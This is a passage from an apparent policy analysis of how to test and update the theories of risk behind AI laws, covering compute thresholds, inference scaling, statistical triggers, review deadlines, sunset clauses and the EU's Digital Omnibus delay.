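Regulators can solve this by basing the trigger on something that happens more often. Haasnoot and colleagues note that peak river flows vary so much from year to year that engineers can hardly detect climate change in them, whereas sea level, population and land use change gradually and are easier to track. The Thames plan counts Barrier closures rather than floods in central London. For AI, a regulator could count near misses or cases in which agents enter systems without permission. It could also have researchers measure what models do in isolated tests with the safeguards switched off, which would separate how dangerous a model is from how well its safeguards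 work.

These substitutes add the assumption that near misses and test results reflect the risk of a catastrophe, which could be wrong if the worst events have causes unlike those of small accidents. A trigger that relied on two or three kinds of evidence would therefore be more trustworthy than one that relied on a single count. It should also give more weight to a disaster than to the absence of one. Ten years without a disaster barely weaken a theory that AI is dangerous, but one catastrophe from a source that the theory had ruled out would greatly weaken it.

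### Theories too vague to refute

A theory must rule out some observation before anyone can write a trigger for it. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act's concept of systemic risk rules nothing out. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, a definition Carey calls recursive. Carey uses the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's phrase "empty formula-like obscurity" to describe the compute threshold, because it does not identify the risks that the law is meant to prevent.

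EU fishing law, which Carey also discusses, had a clearer theory. It regulated the mesh size of fishing nets on the premise that fish stocks would survive if the small fish escaped. Scientists later questioned this premise because taking the largest fish leaves a population less likely to produce large offspring. Although the theory was doubtful, it was specific enough for biologists to contradict.

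The wording of the AI Act supports much of Carey's complaint, because only risks specific to high-impact capabilities count as systemic. Suppose thousands of modest AI models, working together, shut down hospitals across Europe. This would seem to refute the claim that systemic risks come from highly capable models. But a defender could reply that the disaster was not a systemic risk in the Act's sense because no highly capable model was involved, and could dismiss any other evidence of this kind in the same way.

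The complaint is less convincing about the compute threshold. Carey also objects that the threshold wrongly assumes that risk grows in proportion to computing power. Because that assumption can be wrong, it isn't empty, and officials could write a trigger for the narrower claim that training compute predicts dangerous capability while leaving the definition of systemic risk as it is. California's law presents fewer difficulties because it defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms.

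Haasnoot and colleagues found that policymakers may deliberately keep their targets vague, and suggest showing them what would follow from several figures. Legislators who could not agree on a bound of 30% might find it easier to choose if they knew that a trigger set at 20% would have fired in each of the past three years and one set at 40% in none of them.

### Partial triggers in existing AI law

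The five provisions of European and American AI law below contain parts of a falsification trigger, but none has all the parts needed to test its own regime's theory of risk.

| Provision | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: power to change the compute threshold | A claim, in the recitals, that compute approximates capability; a duty to act "when necessary" | An observation that would contradict the claim, a bound and a period |
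| AI Act: yearly review of high-risk uses and prohibitions | A measurer, a period and a report to Parliament and the Council | A stated claim, a contradicting observation and a bound |
| California's SB 53: yearly recommendations | A measurer, a period and a report to the legislature | A contradicting observation and a bound |
| SB 53 as it stood in July 2025 | An observation (developers outside the law seem to pose a substantial catastrophic risk), a measurer and a duty to report and propose a response | A numerical bound and a period |
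| EU Code of Practice: Model Report | A claim that releasing the model is justified, conditions under which that would fail, a measurer and a duty to update | Any test of the theory behind the law |

These are prominent provisions, not a complete survey of AI law, so another statute or bill may contain a full trigger.

SB 53 rests on the theory that catastrophic risk comes from well-resourced developers at the frontier. The July version came closest to providing a test of that theory because it required the Attorney General to report. The legislature later removed that duty and left only a general finding that models behind the frontier may be dangerous. Evidence of such danger would count against the theory, but the finding doesn't make anyone responsible for looking for it.

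The Code of Practice comes closest in form, because a Model Report must state what would undermine the case for release. The Commission requires this of companies for each of their most powerful models, but has not published a similar statement about the theory it uses to decide which models those are. Without new legislation, it could set out the claim, the observation and the bound in its guidelines, ask the scientific panel to advise on the measurements, and promise a public response. That promise would not bind Parliament or the Council, and a later Commission could withdraw it, though only publicly.

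## A worked example: testing the theory behind compute thresholds

The theory behind the AI Act's compute threshold is specific enough to test. The theory is that general-purpose models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP rarely have the dangerous capabilities of models trained with more. According to Barnett, any such threshold works only if a similar claim is true, namely that the models developers can train below it "remain non-dangerous".

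Barnett's other condition is that advanced models need large clusters of chips, which officials can monitor. Developers could break that condition by spreading a training run across many small clusters. This would not refute the theory, because the finished model would still have used a large amount of compute, which the developer would be hiding.

Before testing the theory, officials would have to choose a fixed reference capability, such as carrying out a certain kind of cyberattack in a realistic test. If the reference rose with the frontier every year, smaller models might never reach it, even as they gained abilities that had alarmed officials two years earlier. A fixed reference is a harder test of the theory and suits a law meant to prevent harm.

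| Observation that would contradict the theory | Why it counts | What would not count |
|---|---|---|
| Models below the threshold match those above it on tests of dangerous abilities | The threshold no longer separates the two groups | A small model does well on one school mathematics test |
| Gains in capability come mainly from computation at the time of use | Users can make a model more capable without changing its training compute | Only the largest models gain |
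| Serious harm comes from abilities that models below the threshold were not supposed to have | The theory predicts that such cases are rare | Harm that needs no advanced ability, such as a biased hiring tool |

### How quickly smaller models catch up

Most published comparisons are between open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average lag at about four months.

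The lag in hacking ability is more relevant to the theory, and it is somewhat longer. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The institute's figure for 2025 was six to ten months, but it came from internal tests with no public breakdown by model, so the narrowing is less certain than the current lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

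These figures test the theory only indirectly, because some open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, are well above the threshold. Models that fit on a single gaming chip are better evidence. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches such hardware within a year. A copy of the underlying analysis on Longterm Wiki gives a lag of 6 to 12 months for models with up to 40 billion parameters. By the usual formula, a model of that size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. So most of these models are probably below the threshold. But their developers are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer.

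OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took an estimated 4.94 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about half the EU threshold. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that it performed about as well on a set of external biology tests as o3, a leading model that OpenAI had released months earlier. This is a problem for the theory because it shows that a model below the threshold can come close to the frontier in a field that regulators worry about. However, a single case cannot refute a claim about what rarely happens, and o3 was not necessarily dangerous.

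Smaller models catch up partly through post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which post-training raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%, using only about 2% of the original compute. They caution that small models still seem less able to reason flexibly across subjects, so a good test of dangerous abilities should include several tasks.

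Distillation is another way to catch up, and the rules for counting compute may miss much of it. Erben and colleagues would count the computation a teacher model uses to supply detailed probabilities for a student model to copy during training, but not the computation behind synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. A company could therefore have a very large model write training material, save it, train a small model on it and report only the computation used in that training. New York has gone further by deleting distilled models from its law.

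If dangerous abilities spread as quickly as general ones, the theory holds when the leading models first acquire an ability, but starts to fail for that ability within about a year. That gives a regulator enough time to learn about a new danger, but the regulator can't rely on the threshold to contain it.

### Gains from computation at the time of use

Inference compute is the computation used to run a model after training. It became much more important in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. A user can often get a better answer from the same model by paying for a longer chain.

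The Oxford researcher Toby Ord tried to separate this effect from that of the extra training reasoning models receive. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he first measured how much the extra training helped when answers stayed the same length, then measured the further gain from longer answers. On a set of hard mathematics problems, training added 6 percentage points and longer answers added another 28, or 82% of the total gain. The longer answers cost up to 30 times as much. On two other benchmarks, Ord attributed 63% and 92% of the gain to longer answers.

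Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that such comparisons can mislead because larger tasks take more compute. If an old model does an hour of human work for 1% of what a person would charge, and a new one does eight hours of work, also for 1% of the human price, the new model uses more compute but is no more expensive relative to the work. The objection applies less to Ord's mathematics result, because the problems stayed the same while the cost rose.

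Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its index of general capability. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Inference cannot account for all of the difference, because reasoning models also receive extra training.

Even if most recent gains come from inference, training compute could still limit what a model can do. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested this with results from four benchmarks. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of inference tokens, and each group of models eventually stopped improving as it used more tokens.

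Within those limits, inference could partly replace training. To score 70% on a test of graduate-level science, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The less-trained models used about 14 times as many tokens to make up for a tenfold difference in training compute. The post gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but its token counts support the lower figure.

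Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might need 10,000 times more inference to match one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Applying Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate three times gives an increase in inference of about 3,000 to 16,000 times, depending on which ratio is right, so Ord's figure is reasonable as arithmetic. But the smaller model would probably stop improving long before it used that much inference. Ruiloba Portilla's data come mostly from science and mathematics tests, rely on estimates of training compute and do not cover generating many answers and keeping the best.

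The evidence so far suggests that extra inference compute can make up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute, but probably not a thousandfold one. A tenfold shortfall still matters for a threshold. Most businesses that serve millions of customers couldn't afford to pay 14 times as much per answer, but an attacker who needs only a few good answers easily could.

Developers can also use inference during training. They let a model reason at length, train it to give the same answers directly, and repeat the cycle with the improved model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used this method to become far stronger than any human player of the board game Go. For each move, generating the training example took about 540 times as much computation as learning from it. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the examples depended on the model's current state. Ruiloba Portilla considers this training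 cycle a more serious threat to thresholds than longer answers, because the cost of inference is falling quickly, but found no direct evidence that developers have made it work for language models.

No current threshold counts inference compute after release. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the AI Act, President Biden's executive order and Britain's emerging voluntary code did not address it, and the laws of California, New York and South Korea also count only training compute. Ord notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess a model, but this requirement applies only to models already in the top tier.

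### Had the theory already failed in 2025?

In early 2025, Caputo argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that recent events had undermined the theory. Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs, and some researchers thought that good training text was running out. Reasoning models offered another way to improve performance. Caputo expected that if pretraining reached a ceiling, more companies would catch up with the leaders, and regulators could no longer watch just a handful of developers.

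Erben and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion later in 2025, after describing two ways thresholds could fail. Training efficiency could outpace growth in compute, or developers could stop building new base models and keep improving old ones through post-training that uses little compute. In the second case, capabilities would rise while training compute barely changed. Lowering the threshold would not help, because it would bring in many harmless models without reliably finding the dangerous ones. They wrote that this shift "would invalidate compute-based governance entirely", but saw "no signs of this occurring".

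Erben and colleagues' evidence was that training compute was still growing rapidly. This showed that developers were still spending more on training, but not that the spending caused the gains in capability. Elsewhere in the study, they acknowledged that the link between pretraining compute and capability had weakened.

Counting post-training resolves part of the disagreement. Caputo was writing about pretraining, whereas the AI Act's threshold covers all training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one common form of post-training took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining for Llama 3.1 405B. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, post-training took about 20% of the total. According to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much compute on post-training as on pretraining for Grok 4. If post-training is starting to use much more compute, it pushes models over the threshold,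 which is the opposite of what Erben and colleagues feared.

Caputo's argument is stronger for inference after release, which the threshold ignores. Epoch AI later reported a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, which also gives the argument some support. The improvement could have come from better data, more inference or post-training that used little compute, and each would call for a different response. The theory was weaker by late 2026 than Erben and colleagues believed in 2025, but nobody has shown that it has failed.

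### Harm from models below the threshold

There is little evidence on whether models below the threshold have caused the kind of serious harm the theory concerns. The best-known failures of 2026, in which AI agents broke into real systems, mostly involved models from leading developers, but those companies do not publish their training compute. The incident summaries used in the Commission's yearly review would seldom identify the model, let alone its training compute.

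Reporting rules will bias the evidence. Developers of general-purpose models below the thresholds have no duty to report serious incidents, so regulators will hear mostly about incidents involving models above them. This will seem to confirm the theory even if smaller models cause just as many incidents. A trigger would need incident data that identifies the model and comes from another source, such as hospitals, insurers or cybersecurity agencies.

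Officials would also have to decide whether to measure how common harmful models are on each side of the threshold or what share of all harmful models falls below it. Suppose there are 60 models above the threshold and 6,000 below it, and 30 in each group cause a serious incident. Half of the models above the threshold would have caused harm, compared with one in 200 below it, which is consistent with the theory that dangerous models are rare below the threshold. But half of the harmful models would not have been subject to the law's stricter duties. There is good reason to measure both, because a regime could protect people badly even if the theory behind it were true.

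### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept much of this evidence because they do not expect a threshold to identify every dangerous model. Erben and colleagues want it to identify only the leading models, and would leave dangerous smaller ones to individual designation. Ansari, who is more critical of thresholds, agrees that they are a useful first screen but thinks they must be combined with rules on how companies run their models.

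Ord adds that the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute, since large models benefit from inference too. Benchmarks could not easily replace compute thresholds, because a developer could train a model to do badly on the test.

This is a good defence of keeping the threshold, but it replaces the original theory with a weaker one. The original theory is that models below the threshold are rarely dangerous, so a regulator can mostly ignore them. The weaker one is only that the most capable models are usually above the threshold. That could be true even if hundreds of smaller models were dangerous, so a regulator relying on it would still have to look for them.

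The weaker theory can have its own trigger. Each year, an independent body could rank models by their results on dangerous-capability tests and check how many of the top 15 were above the compute threshold. If fewer than 12 were, the threshold would no longer be a good filter. The body would need developers' confidential compute figures, including those for models below the threshold.

### An illustrative test with twenty models

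A statistical test can turn the first observation, smaller models matching larger ones, into a trigger. Suppose officials state that the theory allows 5% of models below the threshold to reach the reference capability. An independent laboratory then tests twenty models below the threshold, and the trigger fires if four or more reach that capability.

The bound is four because a true theory would sometimes produce one or two such models by chance. If each model has a 5% chance of reaching the reference capability, the probability that exactly k of the twenty do so is:

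P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20 − k)

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k models from twenty. The formula gives a probability of 35.8% for no models, 37.7% for one, 18.9% for two and 6.0% for three, or 98.4% for three or fewer. If the theory is true, the trigger would therefore fire only about 1.6% of the time. If the real rate were 30%, it would fire about 89% of the time. The trigger is less sensitive to smaller errors. At a real rate of 15%, three times what the theory allows, it would fire only about 35% of the time.

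Testing is expensive, so a regulator might prefer to use five models.

| Models tested | Trigger fires at | If the real rate is 5% | If the real rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 or more | 1.6% | 89% |
| 5 | 1 or more | 23% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 or more | 2.3% | 47% |

If officials test five models, they must accept either many false alarms or a trigger that misses a badly wrong theory more than half the time. They could reduce the problem by testing another five models every few months and combining the results, provided they fixed the total number of models in advance.

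The calculation also assumes that the models are independent, meaning that one model's result reveals nothing about another's. But many companies build on the same open-weight base model. In an extreme case, the twenty models might come from four families of five, with each family passing or failing together. A single successful family would then set off the trigger. If the theory were true, the trigger would fire 18.5% of the time instead of 1.6%. If the real rate were 30%, it would fire only 76% of the time instead of 89%.

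Models from different companies can also behave alike. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' decisions about cancer treatment. Two versions of GLM agreed in 80% of their verdicts, but the newer version agreed just as often with Qwen 3.6-Plus, another company's model. Some of that agreement may reflect easy cases. Still, choosing one model from each family would make the results more independent, though it would not guarantee independence.

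The choice of models could also decide the outcome. Most models shared online are small and weak, so a random sample of them would almost never contradict the theory. It would be fairer to draw the twenty at random from the few hundred strongest models below the threshold. Officials would also have to set a limit on how many tokens each model may use, since a model that fails with 100,000 might pass with 1.6 million. They should test open-weight models after fine-tuning too, because criminals could fine-tune them.

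Nobody appears to have run such a test. The trigger would probably fire now if the reference were a capability that leading models first reached two years ago, but probably not if they first reached it last month. Officials should therefore choose the reference based on what could cause serious harm, before they know how the smaller models score.

### Would counting inference be a repair or a rescue?

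If the trigger fired because small models did well with long reasoning, the Commission might propose counting inference compute as well. This would be a fair repair to the theory, rather than a way to shield it from refutation, only if it led to new predictions that could fail.

Adding inference to the training total would not work. gpt-oss-120b needs about 1.6 × 10^16 operations to write 1.6 million tokens (two operations per token for each of its 5.1 billion active parameters), which is roughly a 600-millionth of the EU threshold. If the regulator instead added up all users' inference, gpt-oss-120b would cross the threshold after about 310 million runs of that length. The total would measure how popular a model was, and a dangerous but rarely used model would stay below the threshold.

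Ord describes a better option, a two-part threshold. It would cover any model pretrained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, that its developer has trained to use long reasoning. This fits the evidence that reasoning can make up for some missing training. It also leads to a new prediction, that reasoning models below 10^24 rarely reach the reference capability. The laboratory could test this on another twenty models. If four or more again passed, cutting the figure to 10^23 would be a rescue, and the Commission should accept that the theory had failed.

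The two-part threshold would be harder to apply, because it is more complex and developers could argue about which models it covers. It would also bring in many more models. Since most leading developers now train their models to reason, the lower figure would probably determine which of their models are covered, which would stretch the AI Office's small staff further.

### A trigger for the theory of listed uses

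The AI Act's other theory is that danger depends on what people use a system for. Critics of compute thresholds tend to favour a similar theory. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), for example, objects that American policy came to define advanced AI by inputs such as training compute and chip performance instead of by its observed effects.

Measuring the share of serious harm outside the eight listed areas would test how complete the list is. A different trigger could test whether the listed uses cause serious harm at a higher rate than other uses. An agency outside the Commission would compare verified cases per million people affected. The trigger would fire if a widespread unlisted use had a higher rate than the median listed use for two years in a row, with at least 30 cases each year. The Commission would then have six months to propose covering that use or explain to Parliament and the Council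 why it should stay off the list.

For example, the agency might find 60 cases among 5 million people whose job applications an AI system had screened, and 40 among 2 million users of AI companions. Recruitment would have more cases but a lower rate, at 12 per million compared with 20 per million for companions. If recruitment were the median listed use and the pattern lasted a second year, the trigger would fire. Companies would have to tell the agency how many people their systems affect, including for unlisted uses. Without those figures, a use could look dangerous only because it was popular.

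## Deadlines, expiry dates and automatic changes that force a decision

A trigger achieves little if officials can ignore it. Most powers to update AI rules have no deadline, and officials often have reasons not to use them. Suppose the European Commission raises its compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and frees dozens of models from the strictest duties. If one of those models later helps criminals attack a hospital, people will know which decision to blame. If the Commission keeps the current threshold, many developers and an overworked AI Office each bear a small part of the burden, which is hard to trace to any one decision.

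Updating also takes staff time. *Closing the regulatory cycle?* (Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese, 2016) suggests that the Commission may also have an incentive not to evaluate its laws, because an evaluation could lead to unwanted changes or repeal. So it is not very surprising that the update of the 10^25 threshold stalled even after the Commission had made it a priority.

Legislators have several devices for making inaction harder. They differ mainly in what happens if nobody does anything.

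| Device | If nobody acts | Who gains | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to act "when necessary" | The old rule stays | Whoever prefers the old rule | Courts in theory, but the challenger must prove that a change was necessary |
| Dated report | The old rule stays and the report is late | The same people, and an agency that wants to avoid scrutiny | Lawmakers through pressure; courts where the law allows a suit |
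| Duty to act or publish reasons | The old rule stays, but silence breaks the law | The same people, until somebody challenges the silence or the reasons | Courts, where the law lets them check the reasons |
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Companies that the rule regulated | Nobody needs to |
| Automatic formula | The number changes | Developers if a threshold rises; people whom the models could harm if it falls | Courts, if an agency miscalculates |

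### Why a date matters in court

The AI Act requires the Commission to update the compute threshold "when necessary". Parliament, the Council or a member state could ask the EU's Court of Justice to declare that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. They would have to show that a change had become necessary, and judges usually leave such technical questions to the Commission.

A fixed deadline makes it much easier to win a court case over a failure to act. A 2012 EU law on biocides, which are chemicals that kill pests and germs, required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting substances by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline and said it needed to study the economic impact first. Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost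 four years late and more than a year and a half after the ruling.

A duty to publish reasons gives judges something to examine even when the law sets no deadline. In 1999 a group of organisations asked the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003 and had to explain why. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that its reasons had too little to do with the statutory question of whether the gases endangered health or welfare. The Commission's duty to explain to Parliament and the Council why it has decided not to ban a drug works on the same principle. California's yearly report on its AI definitions is weaker than either, since the legislature may ignore it.

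### How often the EU reviews its own laws

The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* examined reviews that four Commission departments carried out between 2013 and 2016. Of 85 reviews, 69 were late. The average delay was just over a year, and just over 16 months for full evaluations. Some of the delay occurred because member states were slow to apply the laws or report on them, but the Commission rarely explained this to Parliament and the Council.

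Parliament and the Council did not show much interest either. Within six months of receiving 77 reports, Parliament had reacted to 17 and the Council to 27, although they may have used others later. According to *Ex-post evaluation by the European Commission* (van Voorst, 2015), Parliament used only 34 of 220 evaluations to steer the Commission's behaviour, mostly evaluations of laws that had been controversial in Parliament.

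In one of the auditors' examples, EU law used a laboratory test as a proxy for real driving when it limited car emissions. In a November 2013 review, the Commission acknowledged that the test might not represent real driving and that cars on the road were exceeding the limits. Two months later, it published its analysis for a new law on vehicle emissions without taking this finding into account. The "Dieselgate" scandal over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests broke in September 2015. The Commission had found the fault in time to act, but no rule required anyone to respond to it.

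Review clauses are still useful when they produce late reports, because without them there would often be no report. Van Voorst reports that by the end of 2012 the Commission had evaluated only 33% of the major EU laws passed between 2000 and 2002, and Mastenbroek and colleagues found that it mostly evaluated laws when legislation required it to.

The AI Act's first yearly review of prohibited and high-risk uses fits this record. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission missed the August 2025 deadline. The Commission submitted its findings about nine months late and concluded that it was too early to judge most of the rules. Its guidance normally calls for three full years of data before an evaluation, which is sensible for car emissions but a long time in AI. A yearly review can be useful sooner if officials collect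 incident data from the start instead of waiting for evidence of the law's effects.

### Five-yearly reviews of American air quality

The US Clean Air Act has a stronger review mechanism than most EU laws. It requires the EPA to review its national limits for six common pollutants every five years and revise them if appropriate, and it lets private citizens sue when the agency misses the deadline. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026) reports that five of the six reviews were overdue in April 2026.

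| Pollutant | Limit dates from | Last review | Next review due | Years overdue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | About 1 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 2010 | 2019 | 2024 | About 2 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2010 | 2018 | 2023 | About 3 |
| Lead | 2008 | 2016 | 2021 | About 5 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1971 | 2011 | 2016 | About 10 |

The EPA was missing deadlines before the present administration. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* counted more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines for factories, power plants and other fixed sources, and found that the EPA missed 84% of them, by an average of 4.3 years. The institute campaigns against regulation and blames the agency for putting projects of its own choosing first. Yeatman (2014), in an article the institute also hosts, blames Congress for setting far more deadlines than it funded the agency to meet. Both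 explanations can be true, and either way, a legislature that gives a small AI office ten annual reviews should expect it to miss some.

Lawsuits move reviews forward. The EPA tightened its limit on fine particles in 2013 partly because of a court order and a consent agreement (Esworthy, *Air Quality*, 2015). In 2022 the Center for Biological Diversity and others sued over late reviews of the limits that protect the environment from three kinds of pollution (Center for Biological Diversity, 2022). In 2023 the Center and two other groups sued over nitrogen oxides, according to *EPA missed deadline to revise air quality standards, lawsuit alleges* (Daily Journal, 2023).

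By April 2026, however, nobody was suing over the five overdue reviews. Jenner & Block explain that environmental groups expected the Trump administration to reach conclusions they would dislike. The same month, several groups sued to make the EPA apply the stricter 2024 particle limit, which the agency was asking another court to strike down. A deadline that depends on private lawsuits therefore works only when somebody with the money to sue expects to like the result. Yeatman adds that nearly all such suits come from national environmental organisations, so their priorities partly determine which overdue duties the agency deals with first.

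An AI law could avoid this by making a public body responsible for enforcing the date. For example, an auditor or ombudsman might have to take the regulator to court once a review was six months late, whatever the review seemed likely to find.

### Do sunset clauses produce real reassessment?

Under a sunset clause, a rule ends unless legislators renew it, so they cannot keep it by doing nothing. Sunset clauses in the United States have had three quite different results.

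Some renewals become routine. Congress created a temporary tax credit for company research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015. Each expiry date gave companies a reason to lobby, and few of the extensions changed much. In other cases the rule lapses. The 1994 federal ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

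Expiry dates sometimes lead to real reassessment, usually with help from outside. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress gave investigators temporary power to obtain business records in terrorism cases, and renewed it in 2006, 2010 and 2011. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had used this power to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. When the power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. Snowden's leak had exposed the problem, and the expiry date meant that defenders of the programme could not preserve it by delaying a vote.

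American states tried sunset clauses on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about 35 states followed within a few years. Roughly a third later suspended or repealed their laws, partly because the reviews took up so much of legislators' time. None of this reliably shows how often expiry dates lead to real reassessment, but it suggests that they work best for a few important rules on which new evidence is likely.

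An expiry date on an AI safety law would let developers escape the law by blocking its renewal, and blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission's updating powers renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. This keeps the powers from lapsing through neglect, but it also lets them continue without anyone asking whether they have been useful.

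Legislators could set an expiry date for a numerical threshold while keeping the rest of the law in force. The value that replaces it has to be unwelcome to the people best able to delay a decision, or they will wait for it to take effect. For example, the 10^25 threshold might fall to 5 × 10^24 if the Commission neither confirmed nor changed it by a set date. Developers would then press for a timely decision, and so would an AI Office that did not want more models to supervise.

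### Changing a number by formula

An automatic formula updates a legal threshold without anyone having to make a decision. American companies must notify the government before large mergers. In 2000 Congress set the basic deal size for this requirement at $50 million and told the Federal Trade Commission to adjust it every year from 2005 in line with national output. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million. The threshold above which American banks must report cash transactions has no such formula. It was set at $10,000 in the early 1970s and was still $10,000 fifty years later, when adjusting for inflation would have raised it to about $70,000. Banks were therefore reporting many payments that would have been too small, in real terms, to report under the original rule.

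The merger formula works well partly because no single company can noticeably change national output. If a compute threshold were tied to the largest training run, one company could raise it by training a larger model. A formula also assumes that the theory behind the rule is still right. If compute stopped predicting danger, the formula would still produce a new threshold every January. A legislature that uses a formula should therefore set a date to review the theory, and suspend the formula if the review finds that the theory has failed.

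### The Digital Omnibus: moving the deadlines themselves

Deadlines bind officials more tightly than they bind legislators, who can change them. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. That date forced legislators to decide whether to postpone the duties, because companies would otherwise have had to comply from that day. They postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline and less than two years after the Act itself.

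The Commission originally proposed that the duties for listed uses would start automatically six months after it confirmed that technical standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's report on its first yearly review. If the standards had been ready and the Commission had confirmed this in June 2026, the duties would have started that December. The final law dropped the condition and set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. VinciWorks' *The Digital Omnibus isn’t a way to just buy time* reports that Parliament's legal affairs committee had put legal certainty ahead of flexibility in its draft opinion. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but people affected by the systems lost the chance of earlier protection.

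The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* justify the delay on the grounds that standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures that companies would need. They say that starting on time would have raised costs unjustifiably, and that the changes keep the Act's level of protection. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the delay left the existing prohibitions and the duties for general-purpose models in place.

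Critics accepted that the preparations were late but doubted that more time would help. *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, November 2025) reported that experts and members of Parliament regretted the retreat. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act's faults lie in its design, because a single set of standards has to serve fields as different as healthcare and policing, and few organisations are qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once. It says the amendment "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain", but praises the new ban on nudification tools as proof that the EU can fix a specific problem when it wants to. Its criticism that only a few leading developers can tell with confidence whether they cross the compute threshold is weaker, since most other developers are too far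 below the threshold to need a precise answer.

In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli questions the emphasis on standards. Companies can show compliance in other ways, so the Act could have applied without standards, but to work it needed national authorities to enforce it. Member states were responsible for the missing authorities, so the governments that voted for the delay in the Council had helped to make it necessary.

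The delay also affects which systems the Act will ever cover. A company that first sells a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling it after 2 December without meeting the new duties, provided it does not significantly change the design. A competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 must comply from the start. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warns that some sensitive systems could stay outside the Act permanently. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, and most software changes often enough to lose the exemption eventually. But a company that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make its tool fairer.

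The defence is a stronger argument for a delay than for this particular law. Under the amendment, the Commission should have the support measures ready in time, and some of its guidelines have 2027 dates, but there is no automatic consequence if the standards are late again. Companies have seen one deadline move a few days before it took effect, and some will reasonably bet on a second postponement. Legislators could have reduced that temptation by starting the simpler duties, such as keeping records, on the original date.

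### Certainty for developers in the middle of a training run

Forcing regular updates makes rules less predictable. Suppose a developer begins a five-month training run in March that will use 8 × 10^25 operations, under a threshold of 10^26. In May the regulator lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25. The developer has already committed its budget and may now need assessments that it should have started before training.

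A notice period of nine months, about as long as Epoch AI expects the longest training runs to become, would solve most of this. The developer would finish in August and have until February to prepare. The duties would then apply to the model, which would not get the open-ended exemption that the Digital Omnibus gives to older high-risk systems. During those six months a dangerous model could be on the market without the extra duties, so the regulator would also need the power to designate individual models immediately, as the Commission can. Raising the threshold removes duties, so it needs little notice.

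Limits on the size of each change also help, but if they are too tight, the threshold falls behind the frontier. If the regulator may raise the threshold at most threefold a year while training compute at the frontier grows fivefold, then after three years the threshold will have risen at most 27-fold and the frontier 125-fold. A threshold that started at a fifth of the largest run would end at about a twenty-third. A fivefold limit would let the regulator keep up with the recent trend and still prevent sudden jumps in the threshold.

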